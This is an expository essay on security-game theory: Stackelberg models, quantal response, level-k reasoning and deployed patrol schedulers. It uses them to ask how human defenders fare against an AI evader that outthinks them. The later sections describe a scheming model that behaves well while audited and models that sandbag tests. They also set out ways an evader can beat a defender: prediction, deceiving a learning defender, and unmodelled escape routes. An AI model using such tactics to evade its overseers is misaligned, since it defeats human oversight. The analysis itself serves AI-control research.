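# Security games when the evader is more rational than the defender

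## Security games and which side they assume makes mistakes

A security game is a mathematical model of guarding with two players, a defender and an evader, whom most papers in the field call "the attacker". The defender has too few guards, inspectors or patrol boats to be everywhere. The evader studies how the defender spreads them, then goes where the prospects look best. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard have tried out or adopted scheduling software built on such models. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, cite savings to the US government of more than $100 million.

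Anyone who builds a security game has to decide how well each player reasons. Designers of the early systems assumed an evader who never makes mistakes, while later designers assumed a human evader who does. They have almost always assumed that a computer program finds the defender's best plan and that the people on patrol carry it out. In the reverse case, a human defender who makes mistakes faces an evader who makes fewer. People would be in that position if they had to find or contain an AI system that computes, predicts and plans better than they do.

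### The standard model

The usual form is the Stackelberg security game, named after an older economic model of two competing firms in which one moves first and the other reacts. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), the defender has *m* resources, such as guards, and more than *m* targets. One guard is enough to stop an attack on a target, and the evader attacks a single target.

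Each target has four payoffs. If the evader attacks a guarded target, the defender gets a reward *R* and the evader a penalty *p*. If the target is unguarded, the defender gets a penalty *P* and the evader a reward *r*. These numbers can differ from target to target, and the only restriction is that each side prefers its own success, so *R* is greater than *P* and *r* is greater than *p*. The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded, not on which guard is there or what happens at the other targets.

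With too few guards to go round, a fixed posting leaves some target open every day, so the defender randomises. A plan that chooses among postings with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy, and what matters about it is the coverage it gives each target, meaning the probability *c* that a guard is there. Coverages across all targets can add up to at most *m*. For an attack on a target with coverage *c*, the expected payoffs are:

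- defender: *cR* + (1 − *c*)*P*
- evader: (1 − *c*)*r* + *cp*

The defender commits to a random coverage schedule, and the evader watches long enough to learn its probabilities before striking but cannot see which assignment is drawn each day. An evader may know that a guard stands at the north gate three days in four without knowing whether one will be there today.

A leader can gain by committing to a strategy that the follower can study before choosing. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, gives a small example. The leader picks the top or bottom row of a table and the follower picks the left or right column. The payoffs, leader's first, are (2, 1) and (4, 0) along the top row and (1, 0) and (3, 2) along the bottom. If both move at once, the leader does better with the top row whatever the follower does, so the follower picks left and the leader gets 2. If the leader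 instead commits openly to a coin toss between the rows, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so the follower picks right and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

All this depends on the evader having watched the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* examines this founding assumption and points out that security forces often cannot tell how much surveillance their adversaries have done.

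The evader's best response is the target that gives the evader the highest payoff, given the coverage. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the commitment that serves the defender best when the evader best-responds and breaks ties in the defender's favor. This tie-breaking rule sounds like wishful thinking, and a small game shows why game theorists accept it and what it hides.

### One guard and two targets

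In an example from Gan and colleagues, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The evader gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Both players get 0 if the attack is foiled. Each cell below gives the defender's payoff, then the evader's.

| | Evader attacks A | Evader attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
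| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

(The defender could also send the guard home, which never helps.)

Suppose the guard is at A with probability *c* and at B otherwise. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so it is worth 3(1 − *c*) to the evader. An attack on B succeeds when the guard is at A, so it is worth *c*. The two attacks are worth the same when *c* = 3/4.

When *c* is below 3/4, the evader prefers A, and the defender expects to lose 1 − *c*, which shrinks as *c* rises. When *c* is above 3/4, the evader switches to B, and the defender's expected loss jumps to *c*, which is more than 3/4. The defender's best commitment is therefore coverage of (3/4, 1/4). The evader then attacks A and expects a payoff of 3/4, and the defender expects to lose 1/4.

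At exactly that coverage, the evader has no reason to prefer A. Attacking B is also worth 3/4, and the defender would then lose 3/4 instead of 1/4. The standard defence of the tie-breaking rule is that the defender can secure the favourable choice with a tiny change in coverage. If the defender lowers the coverage of A to 0.74 and raises B's to 0.26, the evader strictly prefers A, which is now worth 0.78 against 0.74 for B, and the defender's loss rises only to 0.26. This argument is sound for a defender who sets probabilities exactly and knows the evader's payoffs exactly. But a small error near the best plan can cause a large loss, since a defender who covers A at 0.76 instead sends the evader to B and loses 0.76.

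A more cautious defender might ignore the evader's payoffs and choose the maximin strategy, the plan with the best worst case. Here that is coverage of (1/2, 1/2), under which the defender loses 1/2 on average whichever target the evader attacks. Any other split covers one target with probability less than 1/2, so an attack there causes a larger expected loss.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the defender's maximin strategy is also its best commitment. The example becomes zero-sum if the evader gains 1 at A instead of 3. The even split is then the defender's best commitment and guarantees it at least −1/2. This payoff is the value of the game, because the evader can also prevent the defender from getting more.

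In the original game, knowing what the evader wants reduces the defender's loss from 1/2 to 1/4. The defender gets this benefit only if the evader values A three times as much as B and acts accordingly.

### When the evader hides or runs

In the model so far, the targets are fixed and the evader makes one decision, knowing the defender's probabilities. Search games and pursuit-evasion games, which the mathematician Rufus Isaacs brought together in the 1960s, drop these assumptions. The evader hides or keeps moving, the game lasts many moves, and each side sees only part of what the other is doing. The game is usually zero-sum, and the payoff is the time until capture. In the best-known example, the "princess and monster" game, both players move in the dark, and neither learns anything about the other's position until they are close enough for the monster to catch the princess.

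Randomising matters here as well. Suppose a hider stays still somewhere on a closed loop of road of length *L*, and a searcher travels at speed 1 from a known starting point. If the searcher always goes clockwise, the search can take almost the whole time *L*, because the hider will sit just behind the start. If the searcher tosses a coin to choose the direction, a hider at distance *x* along the loop is found after time *x* or *L* − *x*, with equal probability. The average is *L*/2 wherever the hider sits, so the hider gains nothing from knowing that the searcher tosses a coin. A small change to the map can make the best search complicated. When three separate roads join two junctions, for example, searching the roads in random order is no longer best.

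Containing a capable evader could well involve both a security game, in which the defender guards the ways out of a place, and a search game, in which the defender tries to find an evader that has already left.

### From a flawless evader to a fallible one

Research on security games began with adversaries cleverer than ordinary people, and only later modeled ordinary people.

ARMOR, the program that Pita and colleagues describe, began trials at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, choosing where police should put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From that November it also scheduled dog patrols in the terminals. It allows for several kinds of evader, from amateurs to well-financed professionals, each with its own payoffs and its own probability of turning up. Every evader is assumed to be perfectly rational, choosing the action with the highest expected payoff given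 the probability of each police deployment. The game is not zero-sum, since an evader may benefit from the publicity even if the police catch him.

In the designers' tests, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored higher than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability (1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday). Those scores were calculated within the model, for evaders who behave as it prescribes. Police also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons in by car, but the designers note that this was not a controlled experiment.

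*IRIS* applied the same idea to air marshals, who ride undercover on commercial flights. Tens of thousands of flights a day made the problem very large, so Tsai, Rathi and colleagues worked with the probability that each flight is covered instead of a probability for every complete assignment of marshals. For example, there are 120 ways to place three guards among ten sites, but only ten coverage probabilities. The evader is again an "optimizing follower".

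GUARDS was designed for the Transportation Security Administration and its more than 400 airports. In *GUARDS*, Pita, Tambe and colleagues let the evader choose a method as well as a place. It can choose a method that gets round particular checks, though this reduces its reward. If staff always screen passengers and never luggage, the evader's obvious choice is a suitcase bomb. This evader too observes the plan and then maximises its reward. Writers often list GUARDS among the deployed systems, though in 2011 the agency was still testing it at a single undisclosed airport.

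PROTECT, which the Coast Guard began using in April 2011 to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston, dropped the assumption that attackers are perfectly rational. Shieh, An and colleagues' *PROTECT* (2012) calls that assumption an appropriate first step for ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS, but a well-known limitation of classical game theory. The system instead uses quantal response, a model in which attackers are more likely to choose better targets but do not always choose the best one. By the time of Kar, Fang and colleagues' *A Game of Thrones*, researchers had several competing models of human error and were fitting them to records of past attacks.

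Throughout this work, the models assumed a defender who makes no mistakes. The designers knew that real defenders do make mistakes, and human error was a reason for building the programs. Before ARMOR, the airport police had alternated their checkpoints, on one day and off the next, a pattern anyone could learn by watching. Both the ARMOR and IRIS teams cite psychological studies showing that people are bad at producing random sequences, and the GUARDS team counts it as an advantage that software removes "the human element in randomization".

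Human judgement still affects the airport's checkpoint schedule. ARMOR lets officers force or forbid a checkpoint because they may have intelligence the program lacks. Pita and colleagues give the example of placing two checkpoints on three roads, with a plan that uses roads 1 and 2 together 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15%. If an officer forbids road 3, the checkpoints must go on roads 1 and 2, so the placement for that time slot is no longer random. The program displays a warning when an override departs far from the plan, but the override still takes effect. Human judgement also enters through the payoffs. For Boston, a contracted company of risk analysts assigned a value to every target in the port, and a plan can be optimal only relative to such values.

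### Security games for overseeing AI

Kim and colleagues now want to apply the same tools to AI safety. One of them, Milind Tambe, helped build all four of the systems above. They start from the premise that there are never enough auditors to check everything, and that someone who knows where auditors look can go elsewhere.

They propose three uses. Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. A hostile contributor can corrupt some of those judgements, so an auditor could commit to a randomised plan for rechecking them. Before a model is released, an evaluating body could divide its reviewers among fields such as coding, where errors may be common but minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but far more harmful. A firm that runs several models could treat its tasks as targets and its more reliable models as guards.

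The players in these games are people and institutions. Kim and colleagues say they prefer this to "attributing agency to the AI model itself" because they think existing safety work concentrates on the model and neglects the trainers, annotators and auditors around it. Their attacker can be a malicious person, a contributor with misaligned incentives, or nature, in the form of a worst-case failure.

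A plan that limits the damage from the worst failure on a list of tasks also limits what a scheming model could do on the same list, because the worst case is calculated the same way whatever the motive. But a scheming model, unlike an unintended failure, could study the auditors and behave well while they are watching. Kim and colleagues mention evidence of models that underperform on purpose in tests and act differently under evaluation, which in a game would count as a player's moves. For future work, they suggest asking what guarantees hold against weaker and more realistic attackers than the security game assumes. Research on security games made a similar shift between ARMOR and PROTECT.

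### The roles reversed

In the reversed case, the evader is an AI system that reasons better than its pursuers, and the defender is a group of people with limited time, imperfect information and whatever software they trust.

ARMOR already assumed an evader that makes no mistakes, and within a fixed game nobody can improve on a best response. Against coverage of (3/4, 1/4) in the two-target game, no evader, human or machine, can expect more than 3/4, however intelligent it is. The new assumption is that the defender makes mistakes. The ceiling of 3/4 holds only if the guard's position is really unpredictable and A and B are the only places to attack, and the defender would have chosen those probabilities only after judging correctly what the evader wanted. In the deployed systems, people supplied the list of targets and the payoffs, and they could override the random draw.

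## Quantal response: planning against an attacker who errs

To plan against an evader who makes mistakes, a defender needs some idea of which mistakes are likely. PROTECT's designers used quantal response, a model economists developed to describe how people choose among options. Its one parameter, λ (lambda), sets how reliably the evader picks the best target. An evader that reasons better than people do would seem to have a higher λ, so the model can be used to work out what happens to a defender who has planned for a lower one.

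### The formula

Let *U*ᵢ be the evader's expected payoff from attacking target *i*, given the coverage. The probability that the evader attacks target *i* is

*q*ᵢ = exp(λ*U*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λ*U*ₖ)

where the sum runs over all the targets. When λ is 0, payoffs make no difference and every target is equally likely. As λ goes to infinity, the evader's choice approaches a best response. In between, only differences in payoff matter. If one target is worth a point more than another, the evader is 2.7 times as likely to choose it when λ is 1, and about 150 times as likely when λ is 5. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones.

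The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff in a game is ten times larger, λ must be ten times smaller to describe the same behaviour. The same λ may therefore describe a careless evader in one game and a nearly perfect one in another.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, applied the formula only to the evader. They assumed that the defender makes no errors because a computer chooses the plan. They also considered level-k reasoning, in which each player best-responds to an opponent assumed to reason one step less. They set it aside because the evader in a Stackelberg game sees the defender's plan and does not need to guess it.

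Ordinary quantal response still has the evader weighing each payoff by its probability, only with some noise in the final choice. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, doubted that people do this. They replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what a person sees when looking at a target:

*Û* = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*r* + *w*₃*p*

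Here *c* is the target's coverage, *r* the evader's reward and *p* the evader's penalty. This version is called subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR). From the choices of 33 people in ten games, with λ fixed at 1, the researchers estimated weights of −9.85 for *c*, 0.37 for *r* and 0.15 for *p*. By those weights, raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points deters people as much as cutting its reward by about 2.7 points. When the researchers tested SUQR on 100 other sets of payoffs, its predicted distribution of choices was statistically compatible with the observed one in 51% of them, against 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the sum lowered SUQR's figure to 44%.

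### Finding the defender's best plan

Against a quantal evader, the defender's expected payoff is an average over all targets, weighted by the probability of an attack on each. Moving coverage to a target makes an attack there less likely to succeed and shifts some attacks to other targets. The expected payoff is therefore a fraction with coverage inside exponentials in both the numerator and the denominator.

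The resulting problem is non-convex, so the defender's payoff can have several separate peaks across the possible plans, and a program that always climbs uphill might stop on a low one. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues started the climb from 300 random points and kept the best result, which usually works but isn't guaranteed to find the highest peak.

*Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) gives a method guaranteed to get as close as required to the defender's best payoff. It picks a value for the payoff, checks whether any plan achieves it, and moves the value up or down accordingly. Each check halves the range in which the answer can lie, so ten checks narrow it about a thousandfold. Fixing the value also removes the fraction from the problem, since *N*/*D* is at least *r* exactly when *N* − *rD* is at least 0. A change of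 variables then makes each check a convex problem, in which any local optimum is also the global one.

The change of variables no longer gives a convex problem when there are rules about which assignments are possible. An air marshal, for example, cannot land in one city and take the next flight from another. For such cases the researchers wrote a second program, PASAQ, which replaces the curves in the problem with short straight segments and comes as close to the best plan as the user likes, given enough segments. PROTECT runs on PASAQ. (Harder versions of the problem come up later, with the question of which side large games favour.)

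### The two-target game with an evader who errs

In the game with one guard and two targets, an attack on A is worth 3(1 − *c*) to the evader and an attack on B is worth *c*, where *c* is the coverage of A. If λ is 1, the evader attacks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(4*c* − 3)).

At the equilibrium coverage of 0.75, the evader has no reason to prefer either target and attacks each half the time. The defender's expected loss is then 0.50, twice the loss in the standard model. Lowering the coverage of A draws more attacks there, and the loss is smallest at a coverage of about 0.63. The evader then attacks A 62% of the time, and the defender expects to lose 0.62 × 0.37 + 0.38 × 0.63, or about 0.47.

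The table gives the defender's expected loss under three plans.

| Coverage of A | Evader with λ = 1 | Faultless evader | Evader who always hits the defender's weaker spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (maximin) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.63 (tuned to λ = 1) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 (equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

(The 0.25 relies on favourable tie-breaking.)

Tuning the plan to human error reduces the defender's loss by 0.03 if the evader errs in this way, but increases it by 0.12 if the evader does not. If the defender is unsure whether the evader is faultless or has a λ of 1, the best coverage stays just under 0.75 unless the probability that the evader errs is above two in three.

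The tuned plan also loses less against the faultless evader (0.37) than against the erring evader it was designed for (0.47). The faultless evader always attacks A, where the guard usually is, while the erring evader sometimes attacks B. A more rational evader can do less harm here because the two sides value the targets differently. In a zero-sum game, raising λ never helps the defender, because it never lowers the evader's expected payoff against a fixed plan.

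### Experiments with human evaders

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested plans on people with an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates. The player sees each gate's chance of having a guard, its reward and its penalty, and chooses one gate to open. One gate, for example, has a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3.

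The researchers recruited players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A first group of 80 people played 35 games, and their choices gave an estimate of 0.55 for λ. Data from an earlier experiment gave 0.76. The main experiment used 70 games, with ten defender plans for each of seven payoff structures. Between 80 and 91 people played each game. Players received 50 cents, plus a cent for each point gained or minus a cent for each point lost. They learned their results only at the end, so they could not adjust as they went.

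Plans based on quantal response beat the maximin plan in all seven payoff structures. They beat the standard plan, which assumes a faultless evader, in six, with no significant difference in the seventh. They beat COBRA, until then the best plan against people, in five. COBRA was designed for an evader who chooses some target within a fixed margin of the best one. One gate offered the evader a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, so COBRA gave it no more than 5% coverage. About one player in ten opened it anyway, and losing that gate did the defender serious harm. Plans built on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains, also did worse overall than those based on quantal response.

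Players chose the gate the formula rated most likely only about a third of the time, so it predicted individual choices no better than the assumption of a faultless evader did. But its predicted spread of choices across the eight gates was far closer to the real spread. Maximin had a poor average result but generally the best worst case, while the plan against a faultless evader had one of the poorest worst cases.

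A rival method, MATCH, soon did better without any model of human choice. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, introduced it to limit the damage from an evader's mistakes. If the evader gives up some payoff by choosing a worse target, the defender's extra loss can be at most β times that amount.

In the two-target game, setting β to 1 gives A a coverage of 2/3. A faultless evader then attacks A for a payoff of 1, and the defender loses 1/3. If the evader attacks B instead, the evader's payoff falls by 1/3 to 2/3, and the defender's loss rises by the same amount to 2/3. Setting β to 0 gives the maximin plan, and raising it moves the plan towards the equilibrium. Against the evader with a λ of 1, the defender loses 0.47 with the MATCH plan, almost exactly the same as with the tuned plan. Against a faultless evader, the defender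 loses 0.33 with the MATCH plan and 0.37 with the tuned plan.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in 104 payoff structures, using 363 people and 8,823 games. MATCH did as well or better in more than 90% of the structures. This weakened the case for modelling the evader, because the researchers had carefully fitted λ to data but left β at 1 without tuning it.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues responded with SUQR. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The SUQR plan did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 payoff structures and significantly worse in one. When the researchers gave MATCH SUQR's weighted sum and a carefully chosen β, SUQR's lead shrank to five significant wins against three significant losses. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a better description of what people find attractive, which a robust method can use too.

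The same researchers also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. Against these experts, the plan that assumes a faultless evader did worse than the SUQR plan in all 22 structures, and the difference was significant in 19. The experts' fitted λ was 0.91, and the online workers' was 0.77 in the same games. This means an expert was about 2.5 times as likely to choose a gate as one worth a point less, and an online worker about 2.2 times. SUQR's advantage over MATCH was smaller against the experts, with six significant wins and three losses.

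In larger games with 24 gates and nine guards, SUQR with the old weights had eight significant wins over MATCH and three losses. With weights re-estimated from 388 choices in the larger games, it had 11 wins and one loss. The weight on coverage went from −9.85 to −15.29, although the players came from the same online marketplace. The weights are fitted to people doing a particular task and may change when the task does.

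### PROTECT in Boston

The Coast Guard had no such data on terrorists in Boston. Its experts ruled out both an evader who picks targets at random and one who never errs. With the port's payoffs, an evader with a λ of 4 already concentrates on a single target, so Shieh and colleagues settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. They tried values across the range and chose 1.5, which had the best average result. The figure is therefore based on expert judgement, and the designers described the choice of λ as a problem they had yet to solve.

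As a first step, PROTECT modeled Boston as a zero-sum game, so the best plan against an evader who never errs was also the maximin plan. In simulations, PROTECT's plan gave the defender a higher payoff than the maximin plan throughout the range from 0.5 to 4 for the evader's rationality parameter. But against a rational enough evader, the maximin plan must do at least as well, because no plan has a better worst case.

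The designers also tested PROTECT against three kinds of error, drawing 200 random samples for each test. When the evader misjudged each target's coverage by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, PROTECT's lead grew. When they added errors to the evader's payoffs, PROTECT stayed ahead. Finally, they let the real coverage differ from the planned coverage by the same 10 or 20 points, since the Coast Guard sometimes pulls crews off patrol for other work. PROTECT's plan now did better at every λ they tried, up to 6.

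PROTECT's plan, which is tuned to the evader's errors, was also less sensitive than the maximin plan to the defender's errors, at least for slips of this size and an evader with a λ of 6 or less. The maximin plan typically leaves several targets equally bad for the defender, so a slip in coverage at any one of them gives the evader a better place to attack. PROTECT's plan usually leaves only one such target.

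Evidence from the port itself is more limited. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and fell off on another, and crews did not consistently visit the more valuable targets more often. Both problems disappeared afterwards. A Coast Guard team of mock attackers, who assessed the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might, compared the patrols before and after the change and found that deterrence had improved. Crews also began reporting illicit activity, which they had not done before.

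But the mock attackers had also given the crews new guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement was not due to the schedule alone. The comparison was also with schedules made by people, so it cannot show whether quantal response did better in the harbour than the older assumption of a faultless evader would have.

### Plans that rely less on λ

A defender who tunes a plan to one λ has no guarantee if the estimate is wrong. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Monotonic Maximin*, warned that numbers fitted in a laboratory might not suit real attackers, who are different people in different surroundings. They proposed planning for the worst case among all evaders who never attack a less attractive target more often than a more attractive one, and who attack equally attractive targets equally often. Every quantal evader with a finite λ meets these conditions, as do evaders who follow many other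 formulas for noisy choice.

They illustrate the idea with one guard and three targets. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs, and the last is calculated from their payoffs. Higher numbers are better for the defender.

| Plan | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Worst case, evaders meeting the condition | Worst case, any evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic maximin | 0.37, 0.53, 0.10 | −3.65 | −8.81 |
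| Maximin | 0.33, 0.20, 0.47 | −4.38 | −4.38 |
| Equilibrium | 0.15, 0.64, 0.21 | −3.80 | −7.47 |

The guarantee does not cover a faultless evader. Under the monotonic maximin plan, targets 2 and 3 are each worth about 2.61 to the evader. A noisy evader attacks them equally often, but a faultless one loses nothing by always attacking target 3, where the defender's expected payoff is −8.81. The defender could make a faultless evader prefer target 2 by moving a little coverage to target 3, but only if the defender knows the evader's payoffs precisely. In a zero-sum game, monotonic maximin and ordinary maximin are the same plan, so the guarantee holds against every evader.

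*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is also mainly about ties. In its model, a defender hides decoys in a computer network and an evader picks a machine to attack. The paper recommends planning for a quantal evader as a kind of insurance, even if the real evader follows some other rule.

Their argument applies directly to the two-target game. At a coverage of exactly 0.75, a quantal evader splits its attacks evenly however large λ is, so the defender never gets the result that the standard model predicts. The usual remedy is to lower the coverage to 0.74, but the evader's payoffs from the two targets then differ by only 0.04, and λ would have to be about 55 for nine in ten attacks to fall on A. The standard defence of favourable tie-breaking therefore works only for an evader who notices any difference in payoff, however small.

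Real networks contain many identical machines, and the equilibrium plan creates further ties. In Rahman and colleagues' main example, five machines were tied. The defender expected −76.92 from the equilibrium plan and got about −77.4 against quantal evaders. In a version with older severity scores for the same software flaws, the defender expected about −63 and got about −80. The quantal plan beat the equilibrium plan in all 144 combinations of six assumed values of λ, six true values and four games.

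They also tested a single quantal plan, with a λ of 2, against 18 kinds of evader, many of whom did not follow the quantal formula. It did better than the equilibrium plan against 12, about the same against two, and worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four, all of whom usually or always chose a single best target. It did better by as much as 1.08 points against an evader who chose, among nearly equal targets, the one that hurt the defender most.

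How much this precaution adds to the defender's loss depends on the game. In the main network, the quantal and equilibrium plans were almost identical. One reason is the scale of the payoffs. The values of λ come from human experiments with payoffs between −10 and 10, while the evader's payoffs in the network run to about 100, so the same λ describes an evader who errs much less. In the two-target game, where a λ of 1 means a good deal of noise, the precaution adds 0.12 to a loss of 0.25. The headline gains of 46% to 175% also come from separate runs with rebuilt payoffs. In the main network the advantage is less than 1%, and the paper describes its absolute margins as modest.

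Their results include another case in which a more rational evader is not always more dangerous. In a network of eight machines, the defender did worst against an evader who made a moderate number of errors. Under the best plan for each λ, the defender's payoff was −47.34 at λ = 0.1, fell to −51.19 at 0.5, and then rose towards −48.94 for an evader who makes no errors.

### What human data can say about an AI evader

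Every attacker in the laboratory experiments was a person, and the fitted values of λ ranged only from 0.55 to 0.91. The experiments give no basis for choosing a particular higher value, such as 5 or 50, for an AI system.

Finding the best gate in "The Guards and the Treasure" takes eight short calculations from the figures on screen. People had a λ below 1 largely because they did not do these calculations or cared about something other than expected points. For any evader that does them and wants to maximize expected points, λ in this game is effectively infinite, whatever the evader's general intelligence. The difference between 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for intelligence experts is some evidence of how training changes people's choices, but it can't be used to predict the choices of software that does the calculations.

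Outside the laboratory, a capable evader could still misjudge the coverage or mistake a decoy for something valuable. These are errors of belief, whereas λ describes errors of choice. An evader that holds a false belief but calculates perfectly attacks the same wrong target every time, and so do all copies of an AI system that share the belief. The quantal formula instead spreads attacks over every target, and the most common mistakes are those that reduce the attacker's payoff least. PROTECT's test with misjudged coverage is closer to what a defender would need to study.

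More data could help in principle. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe point out in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* that behavioural models rely on a lot of data about attackers, and they question whether that much data is available in real security work such as protecting wildlife. But the developers of an AI system can run it through thousands of trial games and fit a model to its choices. They would then have to ask whether it plays the same way outside the trials, which is part of the problem of evaders who deceive.

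Without such data, a defender has no good reason to rule out a faultless evader in the way that the Coast Guard's experts ruled out faultless human attackers in Boston. The defender can still plan for a range of λ, but the range has to extend to infinity. In the two-target game, a defender who thinks a faultless evader is at least as likely as one with a λ of 1 should choose a coverage just under 0.75, which is almost exactly what the standard model recommends.

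## What outthinking a defender means, and how far AI systems do it

An evader can outthink a defender in at least five ways: by computing better strategies, predicting the defender's choices, reasoning about what the defender believes, misleading a defender who learns, or finding moves the defender has not considered. An evader can have one of these advantages without the others, and a defence against one may not protect against another. Quantal response does not separate them, because it puts an evader's skill on a single scale, from random choice to a perfect best response.

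### Five separate advantages

Suppose a smuggler knows the search probabilities for hundreds of roads and border posts. A computer is better than a person at finding the route with the lowest total risk, and the smuggler needs to know nothing else about the officers. But more computing helps only up to a limit. In the two-target game, for example, no evader can do better than 0.75 against the equilibrium plan.

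An evader who can predict the defender's moves can exceed that ceiling. The Los Angeles airport police used to alternate checkpoints, so anyone who noticed the pattern knew the next day's arrangement without calculating anything. In the two-target game, an evader who knows where the guard will be attacks the other target every time. It gains 1 on the three days in four when the guard is at A, and 3 on the remaining day, for an average of 1.5. The defender loses 1 every time, instead of 0.25 on average.

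Prediction of this kind needs a record of past behaviour, but reasoning about beliefs can work on the first attempt. A thief who overhears that the guards have had a false tip about the north gate can go to the south gate, even if these guards have never worked at the site before.

An evader usually has to give something up to mislead a defender who learns. Someone with a valuable package to smuggle by air might first send a few cheap ones by sea, let customs find them, and wait for officers to move from the airport to the port. This takes patience but very little calculation. It works only if the defender reacts to what they see, so it would achieve nothing against a fixed random schedule.

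If the guards' model contains only doors, even a perfect random patrol of them will not stop a cleaner who notices that a ventilation duct bypasses all the guarded doors. The cleaner may still be poor at everything described so far.

### Level-k reasoning

Reasoning about beliefs can go on for many rounds, since the defender may also be thinking about what the evader expects. Level-k models start this reasoning from a level-0 player, who acts at random or out of habit, and each higher-level player best-responds to an opponent one level down.

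In a game of hide-and-seek, the hider can choose the attic or the cellar, and the seeker has time to search only one. The attic comes to mind first, so a level-0 hider goes there and a level-0 seeker looks there. The choices at higher levels follow from these.

| Level | Seeker looks in | Hider goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | attic | attic |
| 1 | attic | cellar |
| 2 | cellar | cellar |
| 3 | cellar | attic |

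A level-1 seeker looks in the attic. A level-2 hider expects this, hides in the cellar and wins. A level-3 hider expects a level-2 seeker, who would look in the cellar, so it hides in the attic and loses to the level-1 seeker. Extra depth of reasoning therefore helps only a hider who judges the seeker's level correctly. If the seeker chooses by tossing a coin, a hider of any level has an even chance.

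Defenders can use the same idea. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) applies it to a small test power grid with six transmission lines. The operator can secure one line, and an attacker tries to disconnect one by corrupting sensor data. A level-0 attacker picks a line at random. A level-1 attacker can observe how much power each line carries and attacks the busiest, line 1. A level-2 attacker can calculate what losing each line would cost and attacks line 3, whose loss would cost the most. The operator doesn't know which attacker it faces, so it chooses the best plan against an assumed mix of attacker levels.

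Sanjab and Saad report that this plan improves on the equilibrium plan by 78% when each of the three levels is half as common as the one below it, by 67% when all three are equally common, and by 55% when each is five times as common as the one below. They conclude that modelling an attacker's limits helps less when attackers are likely to be clever.

The printed payoffs give a different result. Under them, the equilibrium plan costs the operator about $110,000 against each of these attackers. The best plans for the three mixtures cost about $94,000, $96,000 and $57,000. They save 14%, 13% and 48%, and the saving is largest when the cleverest attackers are the most common.

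This happens because the level-2 attacker understands the grid perfectly but assumes that the operator is equally likely to secure any line. It therefore always attacks line 3, which the operator has secured. An attacker who thought one step further would attack line 2, and an operator who had committed to securing line 3 would lose about $141,000, or $31,000 more than under the equilibrium plan. In this model, the defender gains because attackers are predictable, which they can be even when they calculate well.

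### Programs that beat people at games with hidden information

In a security game, each side hides something from the other, unlike in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. A player who always does the same thing in the same situation reveals what they are hiding. Programs have now beaten leading human players at three large games with hidden information.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank is revealed only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego.

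In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present the program Obscuro in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

Generals.io is an online war game with half-second turns. Players spread armies over a grid, see only their own squares and the adjacent ones, and try to find and capture the opponent's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors to play the game.

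| Game | Human opponents | Program's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog of War chess | Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Generals.io | "Mithraaaa", by reputation the best player ever | 189 | 67 | 0 |
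| Generals.io | "shimatetsu", one of the two highest-rated players | 32 | 18 | 0 |

Ataraxos learned by playing against itself and shifting probability towards decisions that led to wins. A second network learned from those games to predict the hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of these pieces from the second network, plays out possible moves under each one, and adjusts its choice based on the results.

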